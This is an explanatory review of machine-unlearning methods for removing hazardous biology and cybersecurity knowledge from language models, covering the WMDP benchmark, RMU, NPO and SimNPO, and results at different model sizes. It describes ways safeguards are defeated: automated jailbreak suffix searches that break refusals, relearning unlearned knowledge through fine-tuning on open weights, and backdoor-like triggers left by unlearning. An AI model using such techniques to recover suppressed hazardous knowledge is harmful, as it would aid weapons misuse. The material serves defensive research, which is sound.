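# Machine unlearning of hazardous knowledge and how its robustness changes with model size

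## What hazardous-knowledge unlearning is and how success is measured

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing chosen knowledge from a trained AI model while keeping the rest, without retraining it from scratch. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, trace the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Most early work responded to privacy law, since a person who asks a company to delete their records may also want its models to stop reflecting them. Unlearning was later applied to safety, because large language models learn from much of the public scientific and technical literature, and some of what they learn could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer network. Developers would like to remove that knowledge before releasing a model to the public.

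A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A model's size is its number of parameters. Seven billion is small by present standards, and the largest models have trillions. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the real text a higher probability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using 550 billion tokens for each, most of them from a collection of about 410 million web documents. Fine-tuning is further training of the same parameters on far less text, usually to teach a task or a style of answering. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes between receiving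 a prompt and producing an answer. They change with every input, while the parameters change only during training.

Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and it is hard to remove afterwards, according to the evidence reviewed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026). Unlearning methods are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model, usually with an intervention about as small as fine-tuning.

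### Why refusal is not enough

Developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes how a model responds but leaves the knowledge in place, so a prompt that gets around the refusal (a jailbreak) also gets the answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tested unlearning against a jailbreak, using two hazardous questions that Yi-34B, an open chat model with 34 billion parameters, refused to answer. An automated search for a string of characters to append to each question soon broke both refusals. They then applied their unlearning method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text, and ran the search again for at least fifty times as long.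 The model produced gibberish. With only two prompts and one model, the test illustrates more than it establishes the idea that after unlearning there should be nothing for a jailbreak to extract.

A drawback of unlearning is that much of the knowledge it targets has legitimate uses, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders study the same techniques as attackers. Li and colleagues suggest that a company could serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for vetted virologists and security professionals.

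### The WMDP benchmark

Testing unlearning requires a measure of hazardous knowledge, and until 2024 companies and governments kept most of theirs private. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, gave outside researchers a shared benchmark. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with the data company Scale AI and a consortium of academics and technical consultants, at a cost of more than $200,000. It holds 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Older write-ups, including the center's public announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, give 4,157, the count in the first release. The question writers set out the stages of an attack in each field and asked what a person would have to know at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

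The questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge, because a public test of how to build a weapon would itself help people build one. They cover knowledge that comes before the dangerous kind, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Experts flagged questions that looked sensitive, and the team removed them. An unlearning method might therefore erase the harmless related knowledge and miss the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues checked for this with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, was about as accurate on these as on the public questions, both before and after RMU. This is decent evidence for the proxy, though it comes from one model in one of the three fields.

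WMDP tests factual recall. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score might still lack the reasoning to combine the steps, so a high score does not prove that the model is dangerous. They are more confident about low scores, which they say probably mean the knowledge is missing. Much of the later dispute over unlearning is about that last inference.

Each question has four answer choices, and the model's answer is whichever of the four letters it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on average, and on the 1,273 biology questions it would score between roughly 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of tests. Zephyr-7B's biology score fell from 63.7% to 31.2% after RMU, which is close to chance but still detectably above it.

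A score of 25% is a flawed baseline because a language model can use clues in the answer options instead of guessing at random. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They also showed three capable models the answer options without the questions, and the models got between 50% and 55% right. All three models guessed the same 405 questions correctly. Removing those leaves 868 questions, which O'Brien and colleagues consider a better test.

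They pretrained one 6.9B model on ordinary data and another on data from which they had filtered out documents containing the vocabulary of dangerous biology. The first scored 52.8% on the full biology set and the second 39.9%. On the 868 sounder questions, they scored 43.2% and 34.7%. The filter may have let some relevant text through, so part of the filtered model's score could reflect real knowledge. Even so, a model with little exposure to a subject seems to score well above the 25% expected from guessing, provided it can still process the questions. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations on hazardous text much as RMU does, pushed the ordinary model's multiple-choice score slightly below those of the filtered models. A model that scores lower than one with little knowledge of the subject has probably lost something other than the facts, perhaps the ability to process that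 kind of question.

### MMLU as the check on damage

Severely damaging a model can also bring its WMDP score down to 25%, so researchers report a measure of general ability as well. This is usually accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Good unlearning lowers the WMDP score and leaves the MMLU score unchanged.

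RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score from 58.1% to 57.1%. An older method called LLMU lowered it to 44.7% but removed little of the hazardous knowledge, leaving the biology score at 59.5%. Using both benchmarks makes these cases easy to tell apart.

Average MMLU scores can obscure damage to knowledge close to the target. After RMU, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, and on computer security from 65% to 45%. These are introductory subjects that a developer would want to keep. Virology is one of 57 subjects, so a drop that large moves an equally weighted average by about half a point. O'Brien and colleagues therefore report two MMLU scores, one for the 53 subjects outside the affected parts of biology and one for high-school and college biology alone.

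### Two kinds of attacker

Whether a given drop on WMDP is good enough depends on what the attacker can do. Some attackers can reach the model only through a company's interface. They can send prompts, read the replies and, if the company offers fine-tuning, upload data for it. The company keeps the weights, so it can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. Li and colleagues designed RMU for this setting. They set fine-tuning attacks aside, arguing that the company can always unlearn again just before it serves the model. That argument holds only if the company repeats the procedure after every customer's fine-tuning job.

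The other attacker has the model's weights, and for an open-weight model this can be anyone with enough hardware who downloads it. Casper and colleagues note that such a user can switch off any external filter and alter the model at will, that nobody can monitor what happens, and that the model cannot be recalled. OpenAI can roll back a bad update to a model it hosts, but it cannot retrieve the copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Li and colleagues also tested this case in a side experiment. They applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the base model behind Zephyr, then fine-tuned it on hacking-related text, and its cybersecurity score recovered. The return of unlearned knowledge through further training is called relearning.

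Casper and colleagues also concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. The useful measure against an attacker who holds the weights is therefore relearning cost, the amount of data and computation the attacker needs to restore the model's hazardous knowledge.

### Suppression, removal and untraining

Suppression means that the model no longer shows the knowledge on a given test, though its weights may still hold it. Removal means that the weights no longer hold the knowledge, so restoring it takes as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. A WMDP score can establish suppression, but to establish removal, a tester has to fine-tune the unlearned model and a model that never learned the subject on the same material and compare how quickly they learn it. If the unlearned model learns faster, its weights still held some of the knowledge.

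Early accounts did not clearly distinguish removing knowledge from suppressing it. The Center for AI Safety's announcement described unlearning, in contrast to refusal, as taking the knowledge out of the model altogether. In the paper behind it, Li and colleagues were more guarded, writing that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it alters only three layers of the network. Two years later, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and found no method that makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted data. They consider only that equivalence a meaningful defence where hazardous knowledge is concerned. This standard seems too strict for a model behind a company's interface, where suppression that withstands determined prompting would be valuable, but it is hard to dispute for published weights.

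Triantafillou and colleagues argue that "unlearning" covers two different goals, and they propose calling one of them "untraining". Let D be the whole training set, S the forget set (the examples to be erased), and A the training procedure, so that A(D) is the original model. Untraining aims at A(D − S), the model that training would have produced without the examples in S. Because training involves chance, the standard definition compares probabilities. For any set of possible models, the probability that untraining produces a model in that set must be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining on D − S does, plus a small allowance δ, and the same must hold in reverse.

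Unlearning in their sense has a broader target, A(D − T), where T is every example in D that carries the unwanted concept and S is only a sample of T. This is a model trained without any example of the concept. In their illustration, the dataset consists of shapes and the forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises those two circles because it can learn from the many other circles in the dataset, and it fails only on the rare star. After perfect unlearning, it fails on every circle and every star.

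Removing hazardous knowledge is clearly a case of unlearning rather than untraining. WMDP's biology forget set consists of research papers used to write its questions, and a pretrained model will also have been trained on textbooks, reviews and lecture notes that contain the same facts. A method could untrain those papers perfectly, removing all their influence on the model, and leave the WMDP score almost unchanged. Triantafillou and colleagues add that some forget sets in use may never have been in the model's training data.

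The two distinctions are independent. A method can target a whole topic and still only suppress it. Triantafillou and colleagues do not address suppression versus deletion in their paper, but their definition helps with it, because A(D − T) is the never-taught model that a test for removal needs as its comparison. A weakness of the definition is that someone must decide what belongs in T. That may be feasible for a set of lab protocols, but it is much less clear for offensive hacking, which has no sharp boundary with ordinary programming.

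In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would instead reserve "unlearning" for deleting an exactly specified dataset, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. Yoon and colleagues describe WMDP as a measure of capability suppression, though most papers on hazardous knowledge still use the word "unlearning". The two groups of researchers are close in substance, since both want any claim of erasure to name the model it is judged against.

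### The question of size

Nearly all of these measurements come from small models. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), WMDP supplies Zephyr-7B for evaluation. As late as November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) ran its main comparison on Zephyr-7B and the still smaller Phi-1.5B, with Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B as its "larger models". If a method passes at 7B, with WMDP accuracy falling to around 30%, MMLU holding, and relearning reasonably hard, the result may not carry over to a 700-billion-parameter model whose weights a developer is about to publish. The larger model has probably absorbed more of the subject in pretraining, and it may need fewer examples to relearn it. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need heavier filtering of their pretraining data, and the same question applies to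 unlearning. It is also harder to train a comparison model at that size. O'Brien and colleagues could train filtered and unfiltered twins at 6.9B under a computing contract of $476,000, but the same runs at a hundred times the size would cost tens of millions of dollars even on the same amount of text. Without such a twin, the developer can observe suppression in the large model directly but has to infer removal from results on the small one.

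## How gradient ascent, NPO and RMU change a model

Unlearning is usually a fine-tuning run with an unusual objective, and it may take only a few hundred steps. In fine-tuning, the developer defines a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to the behaviour they want. Each training step computes the gradient, which gives how slightly changing each weight would affect the loss, and then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

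The loss for unlearning has two parts. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write it in a form that most methods share:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is averaged over the forget set and falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted material. The retain loss is averaged over the retain set and rises if the model gets worse at everything else. The retain weight λ sets how much forgetting the developer will give up to avoid a given amount of damage to the model's other abilities. Most researchers use either the ordinary training loss on the retain set as the retain loss, or a measure of how much the model's predictions on that set differ from the original model's.

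The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent, NPO (negative preference optimization) and its variant SimNPO act on the probability that the model gives to the forget text, while RMU acts on the model's activations. In the formulas below, p is the probability that the current model gives to a passage from the forget set, and p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so p and p₀ are usually tiny and their logarithms are easier to work with.

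### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training minimises −log p, which makes the training text more likely. Gradient ascent flips the sign:

forget loss = log p

Gradient ascent is based on the idea that if training on a text lowered the model's prediction loss, raising that loss again should roughly undo the training (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024, *Negative Preference Optimization*).

The drawback of gradient ascent is that it keeps pushing on the weights after the model has forgotten the text. To predict the next token, the model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. If p is the probability of the correct token, the derivative of log p with respect to that token's score is 1 − p. In ordinary training, the push therefore shrinks as the model learns, and is only 0.01 once p reaches 0.99. In gradient ascent, it grows as the model forgets, reaching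 0.99 when p has dropped to 0.01 and staying close to 1 however unlikely the token becomes. Zhang and colleagues show this for a simple linear classifier, where an example that the model has already forgotten still moves the weights by a constant amount at every step.

The loss also has no lower bound. Cutting a probability from 1 to 0.01 lowers log p by about 4.6, and cutting it from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers it by another 4.6, although the second reduction is unnecessary. The weights that produce the forget text also produce grammar and unrelated facts, so continuing to lower the loss eventually damages those as well.

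Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. They measured it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns the biographies of 200 invented authors through fine-tuning and then has to unlearn some of them. Because the authors are fictional, researchers can easily train a comparison model that never saw the forgotten biographies. Gradient ascent soon reduced the general performance of Llama-2-7B-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model, to zero and turned its output into gibberish. When the task was to forget two of the 200 authors, the unlearned model came closest to the comparison model at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated quickly. The best step to stop at differed between tasks, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would predict it.

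Adding a retain loss to gradient ascent, a method called gradient difference, helps only partly. When Fan and colleagues made the same 7B model forget 5% of the authors, its utility score fell from 0.62 to zero under plain gradient ascent and to 0.56 under gradient difference. Neither model resembled one that had never seen those authors. The benchmark measures this resemblance with a p-value, where 1 means that a statistical test cannot tell the two models apart, and both methods scored below one in a hundred million. A model that has never seen a passage still gives it some probability because it is plausible English, but gradient ascent drives the probability far below that level.

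Gradient ascent does much less harm during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on text from which they had filtered medical documents, and took one ascent step on medical text after every 50 ordinary steps. The final loss on general text was only 0.01 to 0.04 higher than a normally trained model's, though the damage was greater in biology, the subject closest to medicine. The ordinary steps probably repair most of the damage to other knowledge before the next ascent step. Only whoever pretrains the model can use this method.

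### NPO and SimNPO

NPO keeps the direction of gradient ascent and makes the push fade. Zhang and colleagues derived it from preference optimization, a way of fine-tuning chat models on pairs of answers of which one is better. They dropped the better answer and treated the forget text as the worse one. If r = p/p₀ is the passage's current probability divided by its original probability, the result is

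forget loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant that the researcher chooses. With β = 1, the loss starts at 2 log 2, about 1.39, because r is 1 before any unlearning. It falls towards zero as the passage becomes less likely and can never go below it.

The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, which for β = 1 is

weight = 2r / (1 + r)

At the start r = 1 and the weight is 1, so NPO has the same gradient as gradient ascent. When the passage is a tenth as likely as it was, the weight is 0.18, and at a hundredth it is 0.02. Unlearning therefore slows down separately for each passage as that passage becomes less likely. For other values of β the weight is 2r^β / (1 + r^β), and a small β removes most of this slowdown. At β = 0.1, a passage that has become a hundred times less likely still has a weight of 0.77. As β approaches zero, NPO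 approaches gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues proved how much difference this makes for logistic regression with at least as many input dimensions as forget examples and little overlap between the examples. The weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. A language model does not satisfy those assumptions, but experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat also favored NPO. NPO with a retain loss was the only method that could forget 10% of the authors, stay statistically close to the comparison model and keep most of the model's general ability. Its answers about forgotten authors were fluent but wrong, whereas gradient ascent produced repeated words or nonsense.

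The retain weight still needed tuning. Raising it from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general performance, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. Raising it from 2 to 5 made forgetting worse. The best value also depended on how much the model had to forget. They used 5 for forgetting half of the authors and 12 for forgetting 90%.

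Fan and colleagues make two objections to NPO, both about its use of the original model as the reference. One is that every passage starts at r = 1, so all the weights are close to 1 early in training. NPO then behaves like gradient ascent and does much of its damage in the first passes over the data.

Fan and colleagues also object that r measures how far a passage's probability has already fallen, which is a poor guide to how much further it needs to fall. Suppose the original model gave one passage a probability of 10⁻² and another 10⁻⁵. Once the first has also fallen to 10⁻⁵, its weight is about 0.002 and the other's is 1, so the passage that the model had memorised gets a five-hundredth of the push at the same probability. In a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, they left one of two forget sets out of pretraining, so that the model knew only the other one. NPO handled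 the two sets much less evenly than their own method did.

This should matter more in large models. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on the same material and found that the larger ones memorised more of it word for word. More of a large model's forget set should therefore start from a high p₀, where the NPO push fades too early.

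Passage length causes a related problem. Because r compares whole passages, small changes in token probability multiply. In a 100-token passage, r falls to 0.01 once the average token has lost about 4.5% of its probability, so the push can nearly vanish while the model still predicts most of the text. Biology forget sets consist of research papers, so their passages are long.

Fan and colleagues' alternative, SimNPO, drops the original model and corrects for length. Let n be the number of tokens in the passage and q = p^(1/n), the typical probability of one token (their geometric mean). In its default form,

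forget loss = (2/β) × log(1 + q^β)

With β = 1, the weight on the gradient becomes 2q / (1 + q), divided by n. At a typical token probability of 0.5 it is 0.67/n, and at 0.01 it is 0.02/n. The weight now shrinks as the tokens become unlikely, whatever their initial probabilities. The full formula has an optional margin, γ. A larger γ requires more suppression before the weight shrinks, but it also tends to speed up the loss of general ability, so Fan and colleagues normally set it to zero. On the task of forgetting 5% of the authors, SimNPO scored 0.99 for resemblance to the comparison model and NPO scored 0.79. Their utility scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.57.

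None of these losses specifies what the model should output instead of the forget text. Di Gennaro and colleagues point out that a passage's probability can fall because a few alternatives replace it, because the probability spreads over many tokens, or because the model's predictions get worse in general. The losses also don't show when to stop training. Developers normally train for a set number of passes, save several versions and test them all, which takes more compute as models grow. Di Gennaro and colleagues instead compare each forget token with the model's most likely alternatives, and stop training once the forget token no longer dominates the alternatives at enough positions in the text.

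### RMU

RMU works on a model's activations rather than its output probabilities. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer outputs a list of several thousand numbers for every token. That list is the token's activation at that layer. It can be treated as an arrow with a direction and a length, which is called the norm.

The developer picks a layer, ℓ, and draws a random direction u, an arrow of length 1 that stays the same throughout. They also keep a frozen copy of the original model. Li and colleagues then define the two parts of the loss as

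forget loss = average over tokens of ‖h − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over tokens of ‖h − h₀‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here h is a token's activation at layer ℓ in the model being edited, h₀ is the same token's activation in the frozen copy, and the double bars denote length. The forget loss moves the activation of every token in hazardous text towards one fixed point, the vector u scaled to length c. The retain loss keeps the activations on harmless text where they were. The constant α has the same role as λ.

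Training changes only the multilayer perceptrons in layers ℓ, ℓ−1 and ℓ−2. These are the parts of a layer that process each token separately, and Li and colleagues chose them because they think the model stores knowledge there. Since the loss depends only on layer ℓ, a training step can ignore the layers above it, which saves memory on larger models. To unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, they alternate between updates on the two forget sets.

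The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues also assembled retain sets of harmless biology and computing text, but RMU did better with unrelated material, because text close to the target tended to reteach the model the target. As a result, the loss has no term specifically for preserving introductory virology, which helps explain why RMU damaged that subject so badly.

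An earlier version of the method pushed hazardous activations in the direction of a novice's activations. Li and colleagues then found that the benefit came from making the activations longer and that the direction hardly mattered, so they switched to a random one. On Yi-34B, the activations on forget text grew much longer after about 200 steps. On harmless biology and computing text, which the loss did not include, the activations stayed close to the original.

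This is why the model writes gibberish. The layers above ℓ have learned to work with activations of ordinary length that differ from token to token. After RMU, they receive nearly the same oversized vector for every token of a hazardous prompt, so most of the information about the prompt is lost. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) shows formally that if the activation equals c·u plus a small random error, the score for each possible next token is a number that does not depend on the prompt, plus noise. Dang, Pham and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B by recording the highest score at each step as the model answered 3,260 WMDP questions. These scores were lower after RMU, a sign that the model had little confidence in any next token. In Li and colleagues' jailbreak test, the unlearned Yi-34B responded to one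 hazardous prompt with little except the letter A and the word "more".

For the same reason, that test is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. The automated search for a jailbreak uses gradients to decide which characters of the prompt to change. If the activations barely depend on the prompt, those gradients are close to zero and don't show which changes would help, whether or not the weights still hold the knowledge.

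The scrambling can also affect harmless use. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* that a single token from the forget set in an otherwise harmless question can make a model misbehave after unlearning with either RMU-type or NPO-type methods. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. The forget loss links certain tokens to a scrambled state, and the link persists wherever those tokens appear. To make the model less sensitive to stray forget tokens, they add a little random noise to the activations on retain text during unlearning.

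### Why settings do not carry over between models

RMU's constant c is a length, so its effect depends on how long the model's activations already are. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), which covers changing a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its activations, reports that activation norms vary considerably with depth and between model families. The same strength would be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. Models also differ in their number of layers, so "layer 7" can be a quarter of the way up one network and a tenth of the way up another.

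Li and colleagues published different settings for each of the three models they unlearned:

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Layer ℓ | c | Retain weight α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7B | 32 | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Yi-34B | 34B | 60 | 15 | 300 | 350 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47B | 32 | 7 | 300 | 1,600 |

The relative depth is similar in all three models, at or just under a quarter of the way up. The other two settings, c and the retain weight, follow no obvious rule. Mixtral has the same number of layers and the same activation size as Zephyr, but its c is 46 times as large. The retain weight falls from 7B to 34B, then rises to its highest value at 47B. These values worked, though a smaller c might have worked on Mixtral too. Even so, this table is not enough to derive the settings for a 700-billion-parameter model.

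The constants also interact. The pull of the forget loss on an activation is proportional to the activation's distance from c·u. If the activations are short by comparison, the pull at c = 300 starts out about 46 times as strong as at c = 6.5, so a retain weight that balances the forget loss at one value of c will not balance it at the other. Li and colleagues searched for the best layer from the third to the last and tried runs of 150, 300 and 500 steps. Trying every combination of just these two settings takes 90 runs for a 32-layer model and 174 for a 60-layer model, and each run on the larger model takes more compute.

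In their work on steering, Dang and colleagues found that RMU can fail when c is smaller than the length of the activations it is meant to change. They kept c at 6.5 on Zephyr-7B and moved the target layer up the network. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but did little from layer 11 onwards. In the early layers, the activations on forget text started out shorter than 6.5 and grew towards it, so the forget loss converged. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5 and hardly changed during training, and the loss never converged. This is probably because the activation at a late layer is the sum of what all the layers below have added. Three edited layers can easily add a large vector to that sum, but they would struggle to cancel one that is already there.

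A developer who uses c = 6.5 on a model with longer activations could hit this failure at the first layer they try. The WMDP score would barely move because the target vector is too short, and the developer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model resists unlearning.

Adaptive RMU addresses the convergence problem by replacing c with β‖h₀‖, a multiple of the activation's original length. This β is unrelated to the one in NPO. Dang and colleagues tried multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 10 and reported results for 5. The target is then always five times as long as the original activation, at any layer of any model, so the convergence problem should not arise. On Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU lowered WMDP accuracy further than RMU did at most layers. The extra reduction was larger on biology than on cybersecurity, and in both subjects it was larger from layer 11 onwards than in the early layers.

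The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the RMU baseline kept c = 6.5 at every layer, including those where that value could not work. Dang and colleagues also concede that developers must still tune β by hand. They argue that their method reduces the search by a factor equal to the number of layers, but this assumes the developer can choose a layer in advance, and their own experiments still searched through the layers. Scaling the target to the activation is a sensible answer to the problem of size, but they did not test it on a large model. Their four models, Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Yi-6B, have between 6 and 8 billion parameters.

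Comparing RMU across model sizes therefore requires deciding whether to retune it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used RMU as a baseline on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They placed the loss at the middle layer of each model, which adjusts for depth, but kept c = 20, α = 100 and 1,000 steps throughout. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used the same c and α for another model trained from scratch, with the loss at layer 7 and only 250 steps. Glarou and Jaggi instead chose an RMU configuration for each of their four sizes. They also adjusted their own method, reducing the strength of the ascent steps from 5 to 3 at 1.03 billion parameters to keep the drop in general performance comparable.

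When settings are fixed, a weak result on a larger model may mean either that unlearning gets harder with size or that the activations have become too large for the value of c that suited the smaller models. Glarou and Jaggi's figures for RMU are the better guide to how the method itself changes with size, although their largest model has only about a seventh of Zephyr-7B's parameters.

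## Suppression on benchmarks at different model sizes

Li and colleagues tuned RMU separately for each of their three models, so their scores show what the method can do at each size after tuning. Few other experiments use models as large. Most stay below 10 billion parameters, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), and the computing power required is one reason. *UCD* (2025) reports that a machine with eight high-end GPUs could run the standard methods only up to Llama-2-13B. The same machine could handle Llama-2-70B with a less demanding technique, in which smaller models adjust the large model's predictions as it generates text. That technique leaves the large model's weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can skip the adjustment.

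### RMU at 7B, 34B and 47B

Li and colleagues applied unlearning to biology and cybersecurity. They left out chemistry because they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. The table gives scores before and after RMU. MT-Bench tests conversation and instruction following, and the other columns are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
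|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (47B) | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Before unlearning, the two larger models scored 11 to 12 points higher than Zephyr-7B in biology. Afterwards all three scored between 30% and 34%. RMU therefore took more points off the larger models, but they also had more to lose. A fairer comparison divides the drop by the number of points each model had above the 25% expected from guessing:

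share suppressed = (before − after) / (before − 25)

Zephyr-7B lost 84% of its biology score above chance (32.5 of 38.7 points, with chance at 25%). The same calculation on MMLU gives the share of general knowledge lost.

| Model | Biology suppressed | Cybersecurity suppressed | MMLU lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 84% | 83% | 3.0% |
| Yi-34B | 89% | 84% | 4.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B (47B) | 82% | 79% | 2.5% |

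These figures show no clear trend with size. With 1,273 biology questions, each biology figure has a sampling error of five to seven points either way, so the gap between 82% and 89% may be due to chance. Mixtral is also hard to rank by size because it is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token.

The formula depends heavily on using 25 as the floor. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to set it higher for cybersecurity. Human raters reviewed 128 of the WMDP questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. A method that erased only the dangerous knowledge would not change the model's answers to those 20, so a model that began at 58% should end at about 30%. This correction multiplies every cybersecurity share in the table by 128/108, which raises Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B to 99% and Mixtral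 to 93%. Those shares would mean almost perfect suppression, but only if RMU left the model's answers to the harmless questions intact, and the damage it did to accuracy on MMLU's computer security questions suggests that it didn't.

The floor for biology is even less certain. If it were 39.9%, the score of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model, Zephyr-7B's share would be 137%, which is impossible for a share of lost knowledge. The formula is better for comparing models than for estimating how much knowledge any one of them has lost. A model that scores low can also still have the knowledge in its weights.

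Few other methods have been compared with RMU on larger models. On Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues also tried three older methods, which suppressed between 11% and 51% of the above-chance biology score and lowered MMLU by 7 to 17 points. After those results, they did not run the older methods on Yi or Mixtral. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, gradient ascent brought WMDP accuracy close to chance on both Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, but it also lowered MMLU substantially on both.

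### Invented facts in one model family

Di Gennaro and colleagues isolated the effect of size better by using four models from one family, Qwen2.5, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on TOFU's invented biographies, then made it forget 10% of them, once with SimNPO and once with MASC, their own method with a built-in stopping rule. They asked the original TOFU questions and paraphrased versions, and scored the answers with ROUGE, which measures the overlap in wording with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

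The larger models learned the biographies better. Di Gennaro and colleagues fitted a power law to the average scores,

score = C × N^α

where N is the number of parameters in billions and α measures how fast the score grows with size. Before unlearning, α was 0.269 for the original questions and 0.111 for the paraphrased ones. Between 0.5B and 7B, a 14-fold increase in size, this means that the first score roughly doubles and the second rises by about a third.

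After unlearning, the two scores no longer grew with model size. α was between −0.04 and 0.02, and the fitted scores ranged from about 0.29 to 0.41 across all sizes. The score for the material the model should keep still rose with size, with α at about 0.15 for both methods. For SimNPO, the fitted score for this material rose from 0.42 at 0.5B to 0.62 at 7B. Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that larger models forget roughly as much as small ones and keep more of their usefulness.

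The rise in scores on the retained material doesn't prove that unlearning does less harm to larger models, which would probably do better on that material without any unlearning. Similar forget scores are also hard to compare across sizes because the models start from different scores. Before fine-tuning on any of the biographies, the Qwen2.5 models already scored 0.20 at 0.5B and 0.43 at 7B on the original questions, since a plausible guess shares some words with the right answer. After unlearning, the 7B model scores about the same as it did before fine-tuning, while the 0.5B model scores about twice as high. The small model may have picked up the style of the answers rather than the facts, because fine-tuning on the other authors teaches that style too. Comparing each model with one of the same size fine-tuned only on the retained authors would settle the question.

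### Real facts from pretraining

TOFU adds facts about fictitious authors to a model in one short fine-tuning run. Hazardous knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, where the same fact may appear in thousands of documents. Results for real facts are less encouraging for large models.

*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) used a reinforcement learning method called PURGE to make models forget famous people such as Stephen King. The model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it mentions none of about 50 terms associated with the person, and 0 otherwise. A separate penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model.

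Zaradoukas and colleagues ran PURGE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Larger models recalled more after unlearning, whether tested with fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions or adversarial prompts. General ability held steady at all three sizes. The researchers interpret the difference in recall as evidence that unwanted information is harder to remove from larger models. They report recall after unlearning but not before it.

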